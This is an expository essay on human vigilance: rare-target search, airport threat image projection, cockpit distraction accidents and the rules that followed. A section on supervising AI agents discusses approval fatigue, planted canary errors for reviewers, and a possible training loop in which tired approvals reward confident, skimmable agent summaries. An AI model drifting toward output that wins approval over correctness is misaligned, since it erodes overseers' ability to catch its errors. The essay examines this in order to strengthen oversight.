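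People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each do 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, people reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. The evidence depends on self-reports, and people who suspect they have just answered carelessly may be more likely to report mind wandering. To reduce this risk, Dewis and colleagues did not tell people whether their answers were correct.

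If planted items work by making people less cautious, they should increase false alarms as well as hits. If they work by keeping people focused on the search, hits could rise without extra false alarms.

### A false gun in a real bag

The airport method is called threat image projection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe its use at a European airport. Each type of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 pictures of threats, including at least 600 of homemade bombs. Each object appeared from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures every year.

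When a passenger's backpack goes through the X-ray machine, the computer may select it at random and merge a picture of a gun into the image at a random position. The screener sees the combined image and has to decide whether the bag is safe. This happened with about 2.9% of bags.

If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the computer immediately shows that the gun was fake. The screener then has to inspect the same image without the gun, since the backpack could also contain a real weapon. If the screener misses the gun, the system reports the miss. If the screener presses the button for a bag with no planted picture, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosive.

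The computer records each planted threat as a hit or a miss. Under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training, and at many airports they can return to screening only after passing a test. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

These scores leave out false alarms, so a screener who called every bag suspicious would get a perfect score while stopping the checkpoint. Some systems for checked luggage instead insert complete images of other bags, with and without threats, so they can count false alarms too.

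### How many planted items a fair score needs

A screener may miss a planted image of a gun because of poor attention, or because the computer happened to place it behind a laptop. Buser and colleagues analyzed nearly 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years to find out how many each screener must see before such chance effects average out. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. Reliability reached 0.7 with about 100 planted threats per screener, provided that the average hit rate was below 90%.

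That is enough for a first indication of who is struggling, but test specialists recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula described how reliability increased with the number of items:

new reliability = k × old reliability / [1 + (k − 1) × old reliability]

where k is how many times longer the new test is. Starting from 0.7 with 100 items, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 items and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. At one planted threat in 34 bags, a screener would have to inspect more than 13,000 bags to see 390.

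Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted threats were more likely to pass the covert tests. An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one data set and none in another, so this much larger study considerably strengthens the evidence that the scores are related to how well screeners detect real weapons.

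Screeners may be noticing that an image looks odd rather than spotting the threat in it. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with projected threats and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

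The follow-up study *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured the effect of these flaws by having 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle to the objects around them were easier to find, but threats that appeared to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, were not. Without the badly angled threats, the estimated miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The flaws therefore make screeners look slightly better than they are, but the scores are still useful.

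### Do planted targets improve detection?

Field evidence that threat image projection improves screeners' attention, rather than only testing it, is encouraging but thin. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. Airports that adopt the system may improve their training or equipment at the same time, which could explain part of the difference.

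Planted threats do not remove the vigilance decrement. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a checkpoint study that used records from the system that plants the threats. Although screeners received planted threats throughout, when workload was high their hit rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell at an increasing rate.

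Laboratory studies can compare the same search with and without planted targets. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of searches with common targets and feedback raised detection. These bursts also raised false alarms, as the explanation based on caution would predict.

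Becker and colleagues found an increase in hits without a rise in false alarms. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. In another block, they also saw 50 extra displays with feedback. These either came in a single burst or were scattered among the rest, and every scattered one contained a T. Both arrangements increased hits in the original displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But it was so easy to tell when no T was present that a change in false alarms would have been hard to detect. Telling a T from an L is also much easier than telling a bomb from a tangle of cables.

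In a second experiment, 160 people looked for two targets, T and O. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. The gain for each letter was larger when more of the planted targets were that letter. A third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 people, who looked first at the shapes that resembled the letter planted more often. The share of targets that they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which suggests that this guidance helped them find more targets. Planted guns might therefore help a screener find guns but not an unfamiliar kind of bomb, although Becker and colleagues think that planting many kinds of weapon might make people look for weapons in general.

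Feedback was not essential. In the fourth experiment, with 81 people, the hit rate for the more frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and the gain was not significantly larger for people who received feedback. The feedback group was more accurate overall, but its advantage was not significantly greater with planted targets than without, so the two groups may simply have differed in ability.

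Some feedback can worsen searchers' judgement. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards caution about reporting targets in studies that gave feedback after every search. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, reinforcing the habit of saying no. Threat image projection avoids this because screeners receive no message after correctly clearing a harmless bag. Caruso and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report one. In a clinic, such false alarms would mean unnecessary further tests for healthy patients.

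Planted targets were also far more common in the laboratory than in airport screening. When Becker and colleagues scattered them, one display in six had a planted target, compared with one bag in 34 at the airport. The experiments can't show whether the airport's rate is high enough to produce the same benefit.

Planted cases may also be a poor substitute for a second person. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding catch trials (test cases with a known answer) did not improve sensitivity over double screening. This is a demanding comparison because catch trials can only make the first reader more attentive, and double screening adds a second reader who can catch what the first one misses.

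### Approving what an AI agent does

People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal, also look for rare problems. A coding agent, for example, may edit files, run commands and test the result, stopping before some steps to ask the user for approval. The request is part of the primary task if the user reads it and would refuse a harmful step, but it is little more than a response prompt if the user clicks without reading.

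Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents encourage approval fatigue. Users have to approve one request after another, and many stop paying close attention. Checking a request properly may require understanding the agent's plan, its earlier actions and a long record of its reasoning, while approving it takes a moment. Experienced programmers also use shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

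The experiments on attention offer an easy explanation for why users start approving prompts without checking them. Approval is nearly always the right answer, so users practise it constantly and seldom practise refusing. Approval prompts have the same structure as Manly's digit task, in which people often pressed by mistake when the rare 3 appeared. Here a harmful command takes the place of the 3. Approving a prompt unread usually does no harm, so nothing corrects the habit. German train drivers learned in much the same way to release their pedal while half asleep.

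Too many alerts can also lead people to stop responding. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. Analysts reasonably learn to ignore the types of alert that are usually harmless, but they can then miss a real attack that triggers one of them.

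A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a user has approval fatigue. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful. A careful user who refuses nine of the harmful requests and approves everything else has an approval rate of 99.1%, only slightly below the 100% of a user who approves everything without reading it.

Reducing the number of requests might help more than asking users to concentrate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what an agent may do unasked, having software check whatever requires no judgement, and letting users review related changes together. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are harmful. If software could safely clear 900 of the harmless ones, the rate of real problems among the remaining requests would rise from 1% to 10%. Planting 100 false problems among the original requests would also produce a problem rate of 10%, but the user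 would then have 1,100 requests to review instead of 100. Filtering is better if the software rarely clears a harmful request by mistake.

Clearing too many cases automatically would return the user to passive monitoring. Conklin and colleagues propose a compromise for a submarine technician who watches for cyberattacks with the help of AI. The system would estimate how busy the crew is from the state of the boat, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. It would send the technician fewer low-value cases during busy periods and more during quiet ones. It would also occasionally require the technician to review a sample of cases, to keep them from automatically accepting the AI's conclusions. These forced reviews are inserted tasks, but they use real cases. Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested whether the state of the boat predicts how well people review.

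### Planting errors in an agent's work

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. If a reviewer misses canaries, an organisation could give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. Unlike self-reports of alertness, this test still works when reviewers' judgement is poor. Their position paper argues for these measures but does not test them.

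Suppose a company's coding agent produces 200 changes a day for one reviewer to approve, and the company plants errors in four of them. In one, a program that should delete files after 30 days deletes them after three. Once the reviewer approves or rejects the change, the system reveals the error, and it must remove the error before anyone uses the program. Removing it is harder than removing a false gun from an X-ray image, because other changes may already depend on the faulty one.

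A single miss would be weak evidence of fatigue. A good reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors would still miss at least one of the four on about a third of days. A tired reviewer who catches only half would miss at least two on about 69% of days, compared with 5% for the good reviewer. A short break after two misses would therefore be reasonable, since an unnecessary break does little harm, but retraining would need far more evidence. If the airport's figure of 100 items applied to code, the company would need 25 working days for even a first indication of who was struggling.

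Becker's experiments suggest that reviewers would get better at finding the kinds of mistakes the company plants, and perhaps no better at finding others. Agents can make many kinds of mistakes, and the most dangerous may be one that nobody thought to plant. The company could draw planted errors from mistakes its agents have made and change them regularly, as airports do with their pictures. It should also track how often reviewers reject good work, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

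Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer might collect the results to decide when people need a break and later use them to judge performance. Some airports already reward and penalize screeners based on equivalent scores. Mitchell and colleagues also warn about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Reviewers whose pay depends on catching planted errors may concentrate on the kinds they expect the company to plant, and their scores could rise while they miss more real mistakes.

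Mitchell and colleagues also suggest measures that don't require planted errors, such as tracking whether people review faster while approving just as much, disagree with the agent less often over time, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are harder to interpret than responses to planted errors, which have a known right answer. A reviewer may speed up because of fatigue or growing skill, and may disagree less because the agent has improved.

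An organisation can also design the review to require thought. Users might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, as the pilot in the cruise example writes down the expected fuel before reading the gauge. Or the system could ask, at an important step, what assumption the approval depends on. Such questions are closely related to the primary task, as Wiener and Curry advised, but if the system asked one at every approval, users would soon become inattentive again.

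Inattentive approval can also affect the agent's training, because developers may use approvals as a sign that it did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop. Planted errors could help interrupt it by showing developers which approvals came from people who were paying attention.

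### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that overseers can reduce harm by taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, or relying on it only when it is right. Planted errors mainly test error detection. They provide little evidence of whether someone could take over the work, and they test appropriate reliance only if the organisation also counts how often overseers reject correct outputs.

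According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act requires overseers to have several abilities. The table shows how planted errors might help with each.

| Ability | Would planted errors help? |
|---|---|
| Watch for anomalies | Yes, by testing whether overseers notice the kinds of error planted |
| Guard against relying on the AI too much | Yes, because a miss shows that an overseer accepted a wrong output |
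| Interpret the AI's output | Partly, if finding the error requires understanding the output |
| Intervene, override or disregard the AI | Only if the overseer has to carry out that step during the test |

Planted errors could therefore give an organisation evidence that its overseers are attentive, but would not be enough to meet the requirement. An overseer who finds every planted error still can't prevent harm without the time and authority to stop the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

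## How inserted tasks cause harm

An operator may miss a real problem because they are busy with a task meant to keep them attentive. A reviewer studying a planted error isn't checking real work, and a pilot answering a quiz question isn't watching the altimeter. Two American flights show how deeply a crew can become absorbed in something else, although neither distraction was designed to keep the crew alert.

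### Four minutes on an indicator light

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401 was approaching Miami with 176 people on board. When the crew lowered the landing gear, the green light that confirms the nose gear is locked did not come on. They broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades while they investigated.

According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the captain told the first officer, who was flying by hand, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then removed the light's lens assembly and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain helped him and twice sent the second officer below the cockpit to check the gear through an optical sight. A maintenance specialist travelling in the cockpit went down to help.

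Nobody was watching the instruments. Nearly five minutes before the crash, the captain may have leaned on the control column as he turned to speak to the second officer. A light push was enough to switch off the autopilot's altitude hold while leaving the rest of the autopilot on. One or both pilots later reduced engine power, probably without looking at the altimeter, and the aircraft began to sink. When it was 250 feet too low, a chime sounded for half a second, and nobody remarked on it. The first officer noticed the altitude only seconds before the impact. The accident killed 101 people, including two who later died of their injuries. Investigators found that nothing on the aircraft had failed except the two bulbs in the indicator.

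The faulty-light accident shows that a small problem can absorb a whole crew for four minutes, and that an alert may not regain their attention. According to *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions*, crews mostly handle several tasks at once efficiently, but preoccupation with one of them is among the more common forms of cockpit error. In Houston, for example, the crew of a DC-9 were so preoccupied with an unstable approach that they landed with the wheels up. But accidents can't show how often such distractions do harm, because investigators study the flights that go wrong, and nobody counted the crews who dealt with a faulty light and landed safely. The faulty-light accident also can't show what a logbook or a quiz question would do, because checking the landing gear was part of the primary task.

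### Laptops on the way to Minneapolis

Northwest Airlines flight 188 is a closer parallel to an inserted task, because during a quiet cruise the pilots took up something the flight did not need. On 21 October 2009, they were flying 144 passengers from San Diego to Minneapolis when they began to discuss a confusing new system for choosing their monthly schedules. Both opened their laptops, and the first officer taught the captain how to use the system.

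Controllers had no radio contact with the pilots for 77 minutes, though the captain thought the conversation had lasted about 15. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists what the pilots missed, including silent text messages from their airline and at least nine cockpit display messages about their position. They heard chatter on the radio but did not notice anyone calling their flight. They realised where they were only when a flight attendant called to ask about their arrival. By then they had flown more than 100 miles past Minneapolis (FlightGlobal, 2010).

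The laptops could have hidden the main flight displays, depending on where the pilots put them. They probably did not hide the screen where the alert for text messages was blinking, so an obstructed view can't explain everything. The pilots also had a personal stake in the subject, since the captain's new schedule meant more commuting, and they had no cue to stop. A twenty-second question about rivers has a clear end and no personal stake. The incident also doesn't show that the pilots would have been attentive with their laptops closed, since they might have daydreamed or fallen asleep.

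An absorbing task may keep someone awake and still leave them unready for a sudden hazard. Mishler and Chen cite a 2018 review by Caird and colleagues, which found that using a phone while driving manually made people worse at detecting hazards and affected the number of collisions. They also cite a 2015 study of automated cars by Miller and colleagues, in which people who read or watched videos were less likely to become drowsy than those who only supervised the car, but had 20 seconds' warning before they needed to take over.

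### The US rule on non-essential duties

To limit distraction, the US rule in eCFR's *Flight crewmember duties* forbids airlines to require, and crews to perform, any duty during a critical phase of flight that is not needed to operate the aircraft safely. Critical phases are taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flying below 10,000 feet except cruise. Prohibited duties include filling out payroll forms, calling to order galley supplies and making announcements about the scenery. The rule also prohibits distracting activities in these phases, such as eating meals and inessential conversation.

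In *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981), the FAA reasoned that crews are busiest near the ground, where one more demand could keep someone from lowering the landing gear. The agency had reviewed 475 incident reports that attributed errors to distraction. Its published breakdown is not very informative about inessential duties, because it sorts the reports under headings such as altitude alerts (209) and equipment malfunctions (91). The agency also looked at reports about paperwork, announcements and conversation, but gave no count of them.

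The first draft of the rule covered every phase of flight except cruise. Airlines objected that short flights have hardly any cruise, and one commenter argued that casual conversation can make a flight safer by keeping the crew alert. The FAA saw "considerable merit" in that argument, which is partly why it allowed inessential activities during climb and descent above 10,000 feet. The rule therefore roughly limits inserted tasks to phases when the crew probably has attention to spare. A strict reading would exclude even a relevant inserted task from the critical phases, since a flight can by definition run without it.

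The sterile cockpit rule would not have prevented the Eastern 401 crash, because the crew were working on a safety problem. It also did not cover the Northwest pilots' use of laptops, because the plane was in cruise. Their airline did ban it. Congress then required a wider prohibition, and the final rule in the Federal Register (2014) bars pilots from using phones and laptops for personal purposes at their stations throughout the flight.

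Pilots replied that they had stayed mentally engaged on long flights for decades with newspapers, books and crosswords, and that tablets had merely replaced the paper. The regulator accepted that such activities help to keep a pilot alert, but it banned electronic devices because a study had found that realistic 3D displays tended to capture pilots' attention. That is weak support for treating an e-reader differently from a book, since the study concerned 3D displays of flight information rather than pages of text. The Northwest incident is a better argument for the ban, although a paper copy of the schedule might have absorbed the pilots just as much.

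### Losing one's place

An inserted task can also cause harm after it ends. The operator has to remember what they were doing, find the right step to resume from and rebuild their picture of the situation, and may get any of these wrong.

Flight 188 went wrong before the pilots took out their laptops. A controller told the crew to change radio frequency, and the first officer read the new one back correctly. He then had to select it with a dial and push a button to activate it. The NTSB thought it likely that he began turning the dial but never finished the change. At about that time dinner arrived, a flight attendant came into the cockpit and the captain left for the toilet, so there was no second pilot to notice the missing step.

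Very short interruptions can cause such slips. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), people worked through a sequence of steps while keeping track of their place. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people went to the wrong step afterwards, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. Other kinds of error did not increase, which suggests that people were still paying attention but had lost their place.

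An inserted task could make someone diagnosing a fault forget some of the evidence as well as lose their place. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports that interruptions usually harm performance, though results are mixed. The results of its experiment were consistent with people remembering only part of what they had seen before the interruption and then working from that part.

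These findings count against interrupting a procedure more than against interrupting a quiet watch. A pilot who is only looking at steady instruments has no place in a sequence to lose, and Ariga and Lleras proposed that leaving a watch briefly helps people return to it with fresh attention. So the machine should wait until nothing is half finished before inserting a task. It could sometimes detect unfinished work, such as a radio frequency that has been selected but not activated, which suggests that somebody has already been interrupted.

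### Extra work at the worst time

A task that keeps an operator busy during quiet periods can overload them when an emergency begins. Suppose, with invented figures, that watching an aircraft in cruise takes five seconds of work a minute and an inserted task adds ten. The pilot is busy for 15 seconds in every 60. Then an engine fails, and flying the aircraft takes 55 seconds of work a minute. With the inserted task, the pilot now has 65 seconds of work every minute and falls further behind for as long as the task continues.

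Automation can make this pattern worse. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) describes "clumsy automation", which makes the easy parts of a job easier and the hard parts harder because it can't take over the whole job. An inserted task on a fixed schedule adds work during both the easy and the hard parts, although the operator needs it only during the easy ones.

Wiener and Curry advised designers to keep peaks in demand from becoming excessive, partly to preserve time for monitoring. They thought operators should learn to treat automation as a helper and hand work to it when busy. An inserted task is easier to drop than most work because nobody has to take it over. But the operator has to remember that they may drop it, so the main danger comes from tasks that keep prompting for a response.

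### Resentment of pointless work

People who think a task is pointless may do it carelessly or look for a way around it. They may also conclude that their employer doesn't trust them. Wiener and Curry suspected that the most important effects of automation would be psychological and social, since these shape operators' attitudes and motivation. They asked how automation would affect job satisfaction, prestige and pilots' self-image, but had no data to answer with.

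There is little direct evidence about whether operators resent inserted tasks. When Mishler and Chen asked drivers how frustrated they had felt, those who had answered questions did not differ significantly from those who hadn't. Distress rose and engagement fell during the drive in all three groups. The participants were students who answered eight questions on a single day for course credit. A pilot who had to answer such questions on every flight for 20 years might feel differently. In Risser's experiments, even a ring tone alone frustrated people more than a mental task did.

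Comments on the laptop rule in the Federal Register defended crosswords as part of how pilots manage themselves professionally, which suggests that pilots welcome stimulation if they choose it. Choice reduces resentment, but it also leads people towards whatever interests them most, which for the Northwest pilots was their schedule. Making an inserted task more enjoyable may likewise make it harder to put down. Relevant work, such as a fuel check, is a safer way to avoid resentment, because pilots can see a reason for doing it and, if it absorbs them, their attention is still on the flight.

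### Activity mistaken for awareness

In the last minute of Eastern 401's flight, a controller noticed that his radar display gave its altitude as 900 feet. He didn't mention this to the crew but asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" The crew said they would like to turn round and come back, and he gave them a new heading. He knew that his equipment sometimes showed a wrong altitude for a few sweeps of the radar. According to the NTSB, this and the crew's immediate, positive reply led him to believe that the flight was in no immediate danger.

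The reply showed that the crew were awake and could hold a conversation, but they did not know their altitude. The Northwest first officer's correct readback was also misleading, because he never switched to the frequency he had repeated. A vigilance pedal requires even less of train drivers, who can work it automatically while half asleep. An inserted task can mislead people in the same way if a manager sees that an operator has answered every prompt and stops worrying about the operator's attention. The manager might have visited the control room if the log had been empty.

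The controller could have reduced the problem by asking the crew to report their altitude, because somebody would probably have looked at an altimeter. The answer would still have been evidence only about the altitude, not about the whole flight.

### How much time a task can take

A distracting task may still prevent more misses than it causes. Suppose that hazards are equally likely at any moment. Let m be the operator's miss rate without the task, n the miss rate between tasks, q the miss rate during a task, and f the share of the watch that the tasks occupy. Adding the task reduces misses overall if

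(1 − f)n + fq < m

When q is greater than n, this is the same as

f < (m − n) / (q − n)

In Mishler and Chen's experiment, drivers missed about 5.5% of hazards without questions and 2.0% with general-knowledge questions. No hazard coincided with a question, so these figures give m and n but not q, the miss rate during a question. If q were 50%, the driver would break even when questions took up 3.5 / 48, or about 7.3%, of the time. If they took up 3%, the driver would miss 0.97 × 2.0% + 0.03 × 50%, or about 3.4% of hazards, which is better than 5.5%. If they took up 10%, the driver would miss 6.8% and would be better off without them.

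| Hazards missed during the task (q) | Break-even share of time (f) | Minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.8% | 26 |
| 20% | 19.4% | 12 |
| 50% | 7.3% | 4.4 |
| 80% | 4.5% | 2.7 |
| 100% | 3.6% | 2.1 |

Even a driver who missed every hazard during a question would benefit overall if the questions took less than two minutes an hour. If q, the share of hazards missed during a question, were no higher than 5.5%, the questions could take any amount of time. A q of 50% is plausible for a busy operator, since the 747 pilots in Casner and Schooler's study missed 58% of the altitude callouts that fell due while they were doing something else. But q depends heavily on how long a hazard stays visible. A pilot who looks up from a quiz after 20 seconds can still catch a slow fuel leak, whereas drivers in the experiment had five seconds to report a car.

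The calculation's weakest assumption is that hazards and tasks coincide only by chance. Suppose the tasks take up 3% of a flight but always come at waypoints, and 20% of faults also appear there because the aircraft is changing course. The pilot would then miss 0.8 × 2.0% + 0.2 × 50%, or 11.6% of faults, twice as many as with no task. For a task tied to events, f should therefore be the share of hazards that arise during the task, not the share of time it takes up.

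The benefit is also uncertain because it comes from one experiment with brief, widely spaced questions. If the true miss rate between questions were 3.75%, which would halve the benefit, the break-even point at q = 50% would fall from 7.3% to 3.8%. n would probably change with f, so a designer can't shrink the task to almost nothing and expect to keep the whole benefit. The formula treats every miss as equally serious and leaves out false alarms.

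### Responsibility without control

In both accident reports, the probable cause is the crew's failure to monitor the flight. The crews had real control because the Eastern captain could have told one pilot to do nothing but fly, and either Northwest pilot could have closed a laptop.

The NTSB's findings about Eastern 401 show how design and company policy limited what the crew could notice and understand. A warning light was supposed to flash whenever the aircraft left its selected altitude, but Eastern's version did not work at low altitude, which left only a half-second chime. The airline also prohibited the autopilot mode the aircraft had slipped into, so its pilots had little chance to learn how small a push would change the aircraft's path.

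Some supervisors have much less control than these pilots. In *Automation, Algorithms and Beyond*, Parker and Grote argue that debates about new technology should pay more attention to how organisations design work, including how much control people have and how much they use their skills. In a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, they write that automation turns people into supervisors of systems they can no longer fully understand, which makes it hard for them to step in.

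Inserted tasks can make an operator seem to be in control when they aren't. For example, a supervisor of driverless trains might answer a prompt every ten minutes. If their display shows an obstacle only 20 seconds before a train would hit it, and the train needs 60 seconds to stop, they can't prevent the collision however alert they are. But the company can cite the prompts as proof that a person was in charge, and one late answer as proof that the person was careless. To be fairly responsible for an outcome, someone needs enough information to see the problem and the time and authority to act on it, and answering prompts provides none of these.

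A broader criticism is that inserted tasks hide a badly divided job. Under the joint cognitive systems approach, designers should change what the person and the machine each do if people can't stay attentive while watching the machine. A quiz may instead improve detection figures just enough for managers to leave the job as it is. This criticism is persuasive when the task is make-work or substitutes for control the operator lacks. It is much weaker when operators get real work back for part of a shift, because that changes the division of labour directly. Inserted tasks can also be defended on practical grounds. Airliners and control rooms stay in service for decades, so a modest task that prevents a few misses is worth having while engineers work on a better design. A company that relies on this defence should be able to say what that design is and when it will be ready.

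### Safeguards

The machine should withdraw an inserted task as soon as demand rises. *What to Automate* (2013) describes the usual remedy for excessive workload, which is to redesign the system to take over some of the operator's work. The system can simply cancel an inserted task. An alarm, a radio call or a hand on the controls could trigger this. The task should disappear silently and not wait in a queue; otherwise, a pilot who has just dealt with an engine failure may face a backlog of questions. Because the machine will fail to detect some busy moments, the operator should also be able to dismiss a task with one action and no penalty.

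A lockout prevents tasks from starting at times when trouble is likely. The American definition of critical phases is a sensible minimum for aircraft. A designer could also block tasks while a pilot is programming a new route, or for the first few minutes after the automation changes what it is doing. Cars could block tasks at junctions and roadworks, and ships could block them in narrow channels. A lockout doesn't depend on an estimate of the operator's state, so it is more dependable than sensors, although it doesn't protect against a surprise in a quiet period.

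When two people share the watch, only one should have an inserted task at a time, and both should know who is watching. The NTSB concluded that the Eastern captain had failed to make sure of this. One commenter proposed a similar limit on the use of electronic charts and manuals in cruise, so that one pilot could always watch the displays. According to the Federal Register, that proposal was outside the scope of the laptop rule.

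Finally, designers should measure q in trials instead of assuming it. If Mishler and Chen's eight questions had each lasted ten seconds and come at random times, about two of each driver's 68 hazards would have coincided with a question. A group of 40 drivers would then have faced about 80 such hazards, enough to estimate a q near 50% to within about 11 percentage points, if the responses were independent. Extra hazards placed just after the questions would show how quickly drivers return their attention to the road. The trial should also include a failure that forces operators to take control in the middle of a task, and a comparison group that faces the same failure without a task. If q turned out to be 80%, a task that took four minutes an hour would do more harm than good, and the designer would have to cut it to less than 2.7 minutes an hour or abandon it.
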